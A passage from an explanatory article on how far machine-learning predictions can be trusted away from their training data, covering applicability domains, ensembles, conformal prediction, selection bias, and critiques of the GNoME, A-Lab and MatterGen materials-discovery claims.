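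The bound also covers only cases like those in the trials. If a share s of future cases is of a new kind, with an unknown failure rate q, the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − s) · 3/n + s · q.

Suppose a system has 300 successes and no failures, but 5 per cent of its future work will be of an untested kind. In the worst case it fails at all of that work (q = 1), and its overall failure rate could be about 6 per cent. Ten times as many trials of the old kind, all successful, would lower this bound only to about 5 per cent. Passing 30 trials of the new kind instead would lower it to about 1.5 per cent, though with slightly less confidence because the figure combines two separate bounds.

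## What a model's own confidence is worth far from its data

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for a population of cases. A chemist deciding whether to make a particular compound would rather know how far off its prediction might be. Many models supply such an estimate, as an error bar or a confidence score. These estimates are often useful near the training data but can be badly wrong far from it, and choosing the candidates with the best predictions makes the problem worse.

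### The applicability domain

Chemists have long dealt with this problem by rejecting some predictions. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure, and users accept its predictions only within a region called its applicability domain. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* lists a defined domain as one of the OECD's five principles for such models. *Chemometric modeling of odor threshold property of diverse aroma components of wine* quotes the usual definition, which adds that predictions should ideally be made "by interpolation not extrapolation".

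The boundary often depends on distance. *Titania*, which describes a tool for predicting molecular properties, takes the distances between all pairs of training molecules, keeps those that are below average, and sets the threshold at

d + Zσ,

where d and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances it kept, and Z is normally 0.5. The tool filters out new molecules that lie beyond the threshold. This is easy to apply, but the formula contains no information about the model's errors, so the value 0.5 is little more than a convention.

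*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses kernel density estimation instead. This method places a small smooth hump over each training case and adds the humps together, so the total is high wherever training cases are dense. The domain can then consist of several separate regions, whereas a convex hull also includes the empty space between them. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the method to a search for materials whose surface electrons are unusually hard or easy to remove. The search gave low priority to candidates so far from the training data that the model's typical error exceeded about half the spread of the known values. As distance from the training data increased, the model's errors grew and its error bars became less reliable.

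A model's confidence score can fail to show that an input is far from its training data. *PROFIS*, which describes a program that designs drug-like molecules, gives two reasons a classifier can be unreliable. A molecule may be unlike the training examples, or it may lie close to the borderline between "active" and "inactive". The program searches for molecules that the classifier rates as active with high confidence. This moves the search away from the borderline but not towards the training data, so the program needs a separate check of how similar each molecule is to its three nearest training examples.

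Refusing everything outside the domain would also rule out many discoveries. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes this dilemma for protein design. An estimate of the likely error would be more useful than a yes-or-no boundary.

### When every model in an ensemble is wrong

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with some variation, such as different random starting values or different samples of the training data. Researchers take the average of the models' predictions as the answer and the spread as its error bar. They hope the predictions will agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

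Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues tested this on carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025). They built four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 members, to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The training data were 4,344 arrangements from graphene, graphite and diamond, with energies from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for the energies of materials. The typical error on held-out arrangements was below 0.01 electronvolts per atom. Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10 per cent and compared the predictions with new DFT calculations.

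The ensembles did well for graphene and graphite near their natural size. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay outside the error bars. As the crystal stretched, its energy should have risen, but the predicted energy levelled off and the 100 models still agreed with each other. Diamond was in the training data, but the stretched and compressed crystals contained local arrangements of atoms that hardly overlapped with those in the training set. Across the tests, the spread of the models' predictions often stayed flat or shrank while the error grew.

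The spread between models measures how much the answer depends on whatever differed between them. It doesn't measure errors that come from what they have in common, such as the training data. Using models of different designs doesn't necessarily help. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) examined three well-known models, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, and found that all three predicted energies and forces that were too low for surfaces, defects and other high-energy arrangements. The models' training data came mostly from atoms near their resting positions, so agreement among the three would not have been an independent check. But an error this systematic is easy to correct, and fine-tuning on a single extra data point did so effectively.

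More recent error estimators work better, but unevenly. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) added three kinds of estimator to existing models. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples in the model's internal representation, another is a small network that predicts the size of the error, and the third is a small ensemble. The estimators were trained on large materials databases, then tested on seven datasets of a different kind, which record how strongly molecules stick to surfaces.

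On some of these datasets, the estimated and actual errors had a rank correlation as high as 0.76. On others the correlation was negative, so the estimator tended to be more confident where the model was more wrong. This happened on three or four of the seven datasets, depending on the estimator, with the simpler underlying model and smaller database, and on one with the better model and larger database. The sizes of the error bars were a bigger problem. On a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 0.5 is the worst possible, some estimators averaged more than 0.35 on the new datasets, compared with about 0.1 or less on familiar materials. Fine-tuning the estimators on data from the hardest new datasets made the correlations positive, but this requires some known answers for the new kind of material.

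### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives error bars with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any model, including a bad one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a simple version, which has four steps:

1. Train the model, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take n further cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and record the size of the model's error on each.
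3. For a 90 per cent interval, sort these errors from smallest to largest and find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

The interval contains the true answer with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 positions in the sorted list of errors, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the data. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor model, although its intervals will be wide.

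The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it may fail for a particular kind of case. If one compound in twenty contains hydrogen, the intervals could miss the true value for every hydrogen compound and still be right 90 per cent of the time overall. Fannjiang and Listgarten say that nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual protein without strong assumptions about how sequence determines function. They therefore suggest using these intervals more for choosing between design methods than for choosing between proteins.

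### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the answer does not, the guarantee can be repaired by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = (how common x is in the new population) / (how common x is in the old one).

Each calibration error then counts in proportion to its weight. The new case gets weight w(x), and since its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error at which the weights, added in order from the smallest error up, reach 90 per cent of the total weight.

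Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 90.2 per cent of the time on test cases from the original population. On a test set with deliberately shifted inputs, this fell to 82.2 per cent. Weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent when they used the true weights, and to 91.0 per cent when they estimated the weights from the inputs alone. However, coverage varied more from one trial to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases were doing most of the work. A common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases would be worth as much is the effective sample size:

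n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

If all 1,000 calibration cases have the same weight, n_eff is 1,000. If only ten of them resemble the new population, and those ten have equal weight while the rest have zero, n_eff is 10. If one of those ten has as much weight as the other nine together, n_eff drops to 3.6.

Even a modest shift can greatly reduce the number of effective cases. Suppose an input follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is δ higher in the new population. For a large calibration set of n cases, the formula gives about n × e^(−δ²) effective cases. With 1,000 cases, a shift of one standard deviation leaves about 370, and a shift of two leaves about 18. Small shifts in many independent inputs add up, so moving each of 20 inputs by half a standard deviation leaves about seven.

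As the overlap shrinks, the new case's weight makes up a larger part of the total. Once it exceeds 10 per cent, the calibration errors can no longer supply 90 per cent of the weight, and the interval becomes infinite. The guarantee still holds, but only because the interval contains every number. If the old population has no cases like the new one, calculating the weight involves dividing by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops a practical version of the method, excludes this by assuming that every kind of input that can occur in the new population can also occur in the old one.

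### The best of 10,000 predictions

In discovery work, people usually choose new cases because the model rates them highly, unlike the cases discussed so far, which came from outside the model's control. Choosing them this way makes the model's estimates for them too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this selection effect its best-known name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

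The size of the effect is easy to calculate if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Let T be a candidate's true value, with standard deviation σt, and let E be the model's error, with standard deviation σe. The prediction is P = T + E. The aim is to find the average T among candidates with a given prediction.

Consider T − cP for some constant c. Its covariance with P is σt² − c(σt² + σe²), which is zero when

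c = σt² / (σt² + σe²).

For normal distributions, zero covariance means independence. With this value of c, T − cP therefore averages zero whatever the prediction is, and so

expected true value = prediction × σt² / (σt² + σe²).

If the errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, on average half of any prediction is error. The formula also applies to the top candidate, as long as the errors of different candidates are independent, because the predictions alone determine its rank.

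Suppose a model ranks 10,000 candidates with σt = 1. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of the predictions is √(σt² + σe²). This gives the following averages for the top-ranked candidate.

| Size of the model's errors (σe) | Top prediction | True value of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
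| 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

The less reliable model's top prediction is higher, but the candidate it picks has a lower true value. Someone who compared the two models by their best predictions would therefore choose the wrong one. The less reliable model is still useful, since its pick is much better than a random candidate, whose average value is zero. But using it to search a larger pool improves the pick only slightly. With σe = 2 and a million candidates, the top prediction rises to about 10.9, while that candidate's true value rises only to about 2.2.

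If the errors are equally large for all candidates, the correction lowers every prediction by the same factor and does not change the ranking. The ranking can change when some candidates are less familiar than others and so have larger errors. Suppose a familiar compound has a prediction of 4 with σe = 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a prediction of 8 with σe = 2. Their expected true values are 3.2 and 1.6, so the familiar compound is the better choice. But this calculation requires the right σe for the unfamiliar compound, and a random held-out test estimates σe for familiar ones. The calculation also assumes that errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than that, the highest predictions can be almost entirely error.

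A new measurement of the chosen candidate does not have this bias, because the error in that measurement did not affect the choice. The same reasoning applies when an AI system tries many changes to itself and keeps the one with the best score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this case.

### Designing candidates with the model

A design program generates new candidates instead of picking from a list. It searches for inputs with high predictions, so it tends to find inputs for which the model's predictions are too high. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this can happen even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

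Testing on held-out data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with an accurate, calibrated model, historical data from random assignment, and separate data for evaluation. The model predicts that the chosen treatment will do about as well as any treatment could, but its real outcome is zero. The held-out cases come from the old population, while the search has moved to a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that simple models with many inputs behave similarly.

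*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same, but the designed sequences depend on the training data because the program chose them with a model trained on those data. Ordinary reweighting assumes that the new cases are independent of the old ones. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by basing the weights on which sequences the program would have favoured if the training data had been slightly different.

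They tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another laboratory had already measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of every possible design was known. They trained a model on 96 to 384 of these and sampled designs with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × predicted brightness),

where a larger λ makes the program favour high predictions more strongly. The 90 per cent intervals contained the true value at about the intended rate, and at most 92.4 per cent of the time. But they became wider as λ increased. With 96 training sequences and λ = 4, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the data. In another experiment, on the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, more than 17 per cent of designs had infinite intervals at the highest setting.

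The intervals can show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, the average predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 a smaller share of intervals lay entirely above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. Someone who looked only at the predictions would have kept increasing λ. For blue fluorescence, the intervals widened more slowly, and the highest λ setting was worth using.

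The researchers in these experiments could calculate the weights because they knew how the training sequences had been sampled, but many projects lack that information. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that when the training data come from a mixture of natural proteins, earlier designs and published papers, researchers have to estimate the weights, and the estimates become unstable as the two populations become less alike.

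### Limiting the share of false leads

A laboratory with a shortlist of candidates mainly wants to know how many are false leads. Ordinary conformal intervals do not provide this number. Jin and Candès (2022) demonstrate this in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* with 41,127 compounds tested against HIV, of which about 3 per cent were active. When they selected every compound that a conformal method with 90 per cent coverage labelled as definitely active, about 80 per cent of the selected compounds were inactive. Even with 99 per cent coverage, more than 35 per cent were inactive.

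This is consistent with the guarantee, because 90 per cent coverage allows 100 mistakes among 1,000 compounds. If 30 compounds are active and all 100 mistakes are inactive compounds labelled active, at least 77 per cent of the compounds selected as active are inactive.

Jin and Candès' own method, conformal selection, directly controls the expected share of false leads. When the question is only whether a compound is active, the method works roughly as follows. For each new compound, it counts the inactive calibration compounds with a higher predicted score, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration compounds. The result, called a p-value, is small when few inactive compounds scored higher. The user sets q, the largest acceptable share of false leads. With m new compounds, the method finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no greater than qk/m,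 and selects the compounds with those p-values.

The probability that a compound is inactive and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Among m compounds, the expected number of false leads below the threshold qk/m is therefore at most m × qk/m = qk, which is a share q of a list of k. This argument is only a sketch because k depends on the data, but Jin and Candès prove the result for any model if the calibration and new compounds are exchangeable.

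With q set at 10 per cent, the method selected an average of about 26 of roughly 8,200 HIV test compounds, and just under 10 per cent of those selected were inactive. To be selected, a compound had to score higher than all but one or two of the inactive calibration compounds, so the method found only about 8 per cent of the active compounds. With q at 50 per cent, it selected about 240 compounds and found 41 per cent of the active ones. A laboratory with cheap tests might well prefer the longer list.

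The limit applies to the share of false leads averaged over many repetitions. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) contrasts this average with the share in a single shortlist, which can be higher. The HIV compounds were also split at random, so the test did not involve extrapolation.

Chemists often favour certain structures when choosing which compounds to screen, so the screened compounds may not represent new ones. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) extends the method to this situation with the same kind of weights as before. This assumes that the chemists' preferences depended only on features recorded in the data.

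### What fails for a new kind of candidate

If a model proposes crystals from a family that nobody has measured, they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the ordinary guarantees no longer apply. Weighting needs calibration cases that resemble the new family, and there may be none. Even if there are a few, the recorded features must capture everything relevant that changed. For example, if chemists avoided certain compounds because of a suspicion they never recorded in the database, weights calculated from the database cannot correct for it.

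The selection formula can fail because it assumes that errors are independent and average zero. The formation-energy models discussed earlier erred mostly in the same direction on hydrogen compounds. If a model overestimates a whole family, members of that family will crowd the top of the list, and agreement within an ensemble will make their predictions look reliable.

Measuring some of the new family can restore the guarantee. If a laboratory measures a random sample of its shortlist, the sampled candidates are exchangeable with the rest, however unusual the family is and however the model chose the shortlist. A finite 90 per cent interval needs at least nine measurements, and with nine, its half-width is the largest of the nine prediction errors. A 95 per cent interval needs at least 19. The sample has to be random, so the laboratory can't just measure the candidates that are easiest to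 make.

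## Materials discovery: confirming that a predicted compound is real and new

Measuring a random sample of a shortlist helps only if the laboratory can make the candidates and identify what it has made, and both are difficult for inorganic crystals. A predicted compound normally has to pass several checks before chemists accept it as a discovery, and each check can miss some errors.

| Check | What a pass suggests | What it can miss |
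|---|---|---|
| Model score | The compound has a low energy | Errors on unfamiliar chemistry |
| DFT calculation | No mixture of known competitors has a lower energy | Effects of heat, unknown competitors, errors in DFT itself |
| Synthesis | The ingredients react to form something | Whether the product is the intended one |
| X-ray diffraction | The product fits the predicted crystal | Other crystals with almost the same pattern |
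| Database search | Nobody has reported the compound | Entries that describe it differently, and compounds missing from the database |
| Property measurement | The sample does something useful | Whether the sample is the predicted compound |

### Energy above the hull

Chemists judge stability with another kind of convex hull, in which one axis is energy. They plot the formation energy of each known compound against its composition and join the lowest points with straight lines. A compound above these lines can lower its energy by breaking up into the compounds at the ends of the line beneath it.

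Suppose elements A and B have a formation energy of zero and the known compound AB has one of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. A new compound, A₃B, is a quarter B, so its composition is halfway between A and AB, where the line between them is at −0.5. If DFT gives A₃B a formation energy of −0.45, it is 0.05 above the hull. It is far more stable than the separate elements, but less stable than a mixture of A and AB. Whether a compound is judged stable depends on a small difference between large numbers. Leaving a competing compound out of the comparison can also make a new compound look more stable than it is.

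Materials above the hull can exist. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of measured inorganic crystals. About half of the materials in the database lie above the hull in DFT calculations, but 90 per cent of those are within 0.067 electronvolts per atom of it. Distance from the hull is therefore a useful filter, though no known recipe may produce a given compound that lies on the hull.

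### Why a small average error leaves many false positives

Matbench Discovery ranks models by how well they reproduce DFT results, including whether a crystal is on the hull. The table shows four models from its November 2026 leaderboard. Precision is the share of crystals a model labels stable that are also stable according to DFT.

| Model | Year | Average error (eV per atom) | Accuracy | Precision |
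|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 2022 | 0.075 | 81% | 44% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 2023 | 0.057 | 88% | 58% |
| DPA-4.0.1-Pro-MPtrj | 2026 | 0.029 | 96% | 86% |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 2026 | 0.017 | 98% | 93% |

MACE-MP-0 has a small average error and classifies 88 per cent of crystals correctly, yet 42 per cent of those it labels stable are unstable. Its scores imply that about 153 in every 1,000 test crystals are stable, but it labels about 211 as stable, of which 89 are false positives. False positives are common because most of the crystals are unstable, and many of these are only just above the hull, where a small error can make them appear stable. If errors are normally distributed with an average size of 0.057, a crystal 0.03 above the hull has a 34 per cent chance of appearing stable. With an average error of 0.017, the chance is 8 per cent.

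The last model in the table ranks first overall, with a combined score of 0.913, followed by two others at 0.912 and 0.910. Half of that score depends on finding stable crystals and the rest on predicting vibrations and geometry. The third model was trained on the same 146,000 materials as MACE-MP-0, so more training data cannot explain the improvement in precision from 58 to 86 per cent.

However, Matbench Discovery treats DFT as ground truth. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) cites a comparison of DFT with experiments on 646 reactions in which compounds break down into other compounds. The standard version of DFT was off by 0.07 electronvolts per atom on average, about four times the leading model's error in reproducing DFT.

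### GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a search that used neural networks to propose crystals and DFT to check them. It found 2.2 million structures below the hull of previously known materials. Many of these were displaced by other new structures, leaving 381,000 on the updated hull. About 61 per cent of those came from replacing some of the atoms in existing structures, which means that many closely resemble those structures.

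A search that keeps the compounds with the lowest calculated energies also keeps some whose energies are too low by mistake, so the GNoME team recalculated some of its crystals with a newer version of DFT called r²SCAN. It reported that 84 per cent of its compounds of two or three elements stayed stable, as did 87 per cent of those with four. Aduru broke the released results down by chemistry. The two versions disagreed about the stability of 4 per cent of one group of four-element metallic compounds, but 31 per cent of one group of four-element oxides. These figures don't show which version is right, and the GNoME team didn't explain how it chose the crystals to recalculate. Still, a chemist planning to make an oxide should not rely on the overall 13 per cent disagreement for four-element compounds.

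Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* whether GNoME's compounds were credible, new and useful, and found little evidence that any were all three. They looked at the first 250 entries in a public selection and at ten random entries from the full list of about 385,000. Some entries seemed chemically implausible, such as TbSmF₃₀, a fluoride that contains whole fluorine molecules. About 11 per cent of the full list contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. They pointed out that chemists usually call a compound a "material" only once it has shown some use.

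Their most important objection was about disorder. In many real crystals, two elements share the same positions at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for instance, can form a mixed crystal in which any metal position may hold sodium or potassium. Standard DFT calculations require a definite atom in every position, so they represent such a crystal as a regular pattern. This pattern usually has lower symmetry than the real crystal and can look like a new compound.

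Heat favours disorder. When equal numbers of two kinds of atom mix at random over a set of positions, the free energy falls by

kT ln 2

per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 electronvolts. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, has separate positions for terbium and samarium. These make up two of its five atoms, so mixing them would lower the free energy by about 0.03 electronvolts per atom. The ordered pattern could win only if it saved more energy than that, which is unlikely because the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. GNoME's calculations apply at absolute zero, where the mixing term vanishes, and they originally counted a compound as stable only within 0.00005 electronvolts per atom of the hull. An effect hundreds of times larger was missing.

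Symmetry statistics suggest that artificial ordering is common. The four most frequent symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and together cover about a third of the entries. Only one of the 24 most frequent types in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1 per cent of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri also found a counterpart in the ICSD for all ten entries they sampled at random. Because the sample is so small, up to 26 per cent of entries could still have no counterpart. A compound also isn't a duplicate just because it has a counterpart with different elements.

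In contrast, an automatic comparison in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) classes 62 per cent of GNoME's proposals as remote from experimentally known crystals in both formula and structure. The two findings may both be right. Splitting one shared position into several changes the recorded formula and structure, so a program that does not undo the ordering could class a known compound as remote.

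*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on measured crystals from the ICSD. It predicts from the formula alone whether a compound will be disordered, meaning that different elements share positions in the crystal, and it was right 90 per cent of the time on a random test set. It labelled 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's compounds as probably disordered, compared with 35 per cent of the ICSD crystals used to develop it.

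At the stricter setting, which gave the 80 per cent figure, the classifier wrongly flagged just under 5 per cent of ordered crystals in its own test. If that rate held for GNoME, at least 79 per cent of the entries would be disordered. But Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's formulas differ greatly from those in the training data, so the error rate may not carry over. The classifier did flag nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries. Most of GNoME's entries are probably disordered in reality, but the exact share is uncertain. The ordered versions may still be useful for estimating the properties of the real materials.

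Some GNoME predictions are certainly right. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures by the time GNoME was published. That count doesn't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predicted structures chemists had tried and failed to make.

### A-Lab and its correction

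A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots mix and heat powders and measure the products, while software classifies each synthesis as a success or failure and selects what to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The team had chosen the targets using calculations from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials.

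A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives each crystal a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software starts with a proposed crystal structure, calculates its pattern, and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. The fit can be good even if the structure is wrong, since different crystals can produce the same powder pattern. Elements with similar numbers of electrons also scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern may not show whether their atoms occupy separate sites in the crystal or are mixed randomly across the same sites.

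Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of A-Lab's products were new. In their view, the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. Some of the fits were very poor, and a mixture of known compounds often explained the diffraction pattern better than the target compound did. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab had mistaken for new ordered ones.

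The method of choosing targets made this mistake likely. A-Lab counted a compound as new if the Materials Project listed it as theoretical, meaning it had no entry in the ICSD. But the Materials Project contains no disordered crystals. If a compound is known only in a disordered form, the database can list an ordered version of it as theoretical.

Leeman and colleagues also criticised the test because the software checked for evidence that the target had formed, but not whether known compounds made from the same ingredients could explain the pattern. A reaction intended to make XYZ might instead produce XY and XZ, or leave some of the ingredients unchanged.

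Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already responded to early versions of these criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he presented further data as confirmation that A-Lab had made the reported compounds. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. His reply is a fair defence of the robotics, but it doesn't address the objection about novelty.

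In *Author Correction* (*Nature*, 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The corrected success rate is 63 per cent (36 of 57 targets) instead of 71. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and the original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

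The correction settles the dispute about novelty largely in the critics' favour, but the one about identity is harder to judge. The new analysis is more credible than the original automated one because reviewers assessed it, but it used the same diffraction patterns. If a pattern cannot distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, fitting it more carefully won't show which was made. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future campaigns add an independent type of measurement and count attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds separately.

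Speed makes this more important. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of that advantage disappears if an expert still has to check each product's diffraction pattern.

### MatterGen's showpiece

MatterGen, which Microsoft introduced in January 2025, is a diffusion model that generates crystals by starting with a random arrangement of atoms and removing the randomness step by step. Users can request a particular property. The MatterGen team requested a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They chose TaCr₂O₆ from the results, made a sample and measured 169 gigapascals. Microsoft calls TaCr₂O₆ a "novel material" and presents it as experimental validation of the work.

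Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the MatterGen team's sample was a known compound. The team had acknowledged that tantalum and chromium shared positions in the sample, whereas the model had predicted an ordered crystal. Juelsholt compared this disordered structure with one described in 1971 and 1972, which contains equal amounts of the two metals. The two structures look different at first because they were described in different orientations. When one is rotated by 90 degrees, its atoms are in the same places as the other's, within measurement uncertainty.

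The older compound was in the reference collection that the MatterGen team used to check for novelty, and the training data contained at least three ordered versions of it. Juelsholt blames the missed match on disorder and on the different ways crystallographers can describe the same crystal.

Juelsholt also refitted the team's published diffraction pattern. The original fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. The assumed vibration affects the estimated share of each metal. With a realistic value, chromium made up about 57 per cent of the metal atoms instead of the intended 67. The new fit was better, and it raised the estimated share of a chromium oxide impurity from 2 to 10 per cent. So the sample was closer to the known compound than the predicted compound was.

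There are some reasons for caution. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, and chemists disagree about whether a new point in a known range of mixtures counts as a new material. Juelsholt did not make a new sample and accepts that the revised composition could also be wrong because the MatterGen team had not described its instrument. The only previously reported compounds Juelsholt found among MatterGen's other public predictions were some iron oxides, which the team had already recognised as probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publication, so the paper contains no reply from them.

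Even so, the case for novelty looks weak. The sample's measured value of 169 gigapascals was reasonably close to the target, but that doesn't show that the sample was the predicted crystal. The known compound has a reported value of 181 gigapascals, so a literature search would have found a slightly better material.

### Predicting what a laboratory can make

Some researchers train models to predict directly whether a compound can be made. Chemists rarely publish their failures, so the models learn from known compounds and from unreported ones, some of which may be easy to make. Developers usually test such a model by measuring the share of known compounds it classifies as makeable, which is typically 80 to 90 per cent, but a model that classified every compound as makeable would score 100 per cent.

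Schlesinger and colleagues looked for false positives in another way. They generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides, calculated how far each was above the hull, and searched for recipes whose ingredients would form the target more readily than competing products. Competition from other products can vary greatly between compounds at the same distance from the hull. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are both about 0.03 electronvolts per atom above it, but the competition is much stronger for LaNb₃O₉.

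Only 40 per cent of the hypothetical oxides were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, and only 16 per cent also had a reasonably selective recipe. Yet three of the four models predicted that between 50 and 77 per cent could be made. For 679 oxides more than 0.2 electronvolts per atom above the hull, the same three models predicted that between 39 and 66 per cent could be made. The fourth model, SynthNN, predicted that 14 per cent of all the oxides could be made, but it may be too strict, because it predicted that three quarters of those on the hull could not be.

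Nobody tried to make these oxides, so the comparison shows that the models conflict with what chemists know about energy, but it doesn't give a true error rate. Another limitation is that the energies came from a machine-learning model, CHGNet. However, earlier work found that CHGNet tends to slightly overestimate how stable generated crystals are, so correcting this would probably make the three models look worse.

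### Generative models against ion exchange

A new method should also outperform an older one. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, tested four generative models against two simple methods. One was ion exchange, which replaces ions in a known crystal with others that often occupy similar positions. The other put random elements into known structures, as long as the charges balanced. For each method, they took 500 compounds that were not in the Materials Project and used DFT to find which were on or below the hull.

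| Method | Stable compounds | Structures of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Random elements in known structures | 1.4% | 0% |

Ion exchange was three times as successful as the best generative model, although MatterGen's success rate rose to 5.4 per cent with more training data. The MatterGen team had earlier reported a rate of about 38 per cent, but counted anything within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull as stable.

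The main attraction of generative models is that they can produce new types of structure, which ion exchange can't. None of the about 91 new types in this test were stable. If new types were as likely to be stable as the models' other compounds, about two would be expected to be stable, and there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding none. The result is therefore weak evidence that new types are less likely to be stable.

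Generative models also did better on one task, producing compounds with a band gap (an electronic property) near 3 electronvolts. FTCP got within 0.5 electronvolts of the target for 61 per cent of its compounds, compared with 37 per cent for ion exchange. Known materials with such band gaps are common, but the training data had few examples of materials with a very high bulk modulus. When that was the target, FTCP succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time and ion exchange 8.6 per cent.

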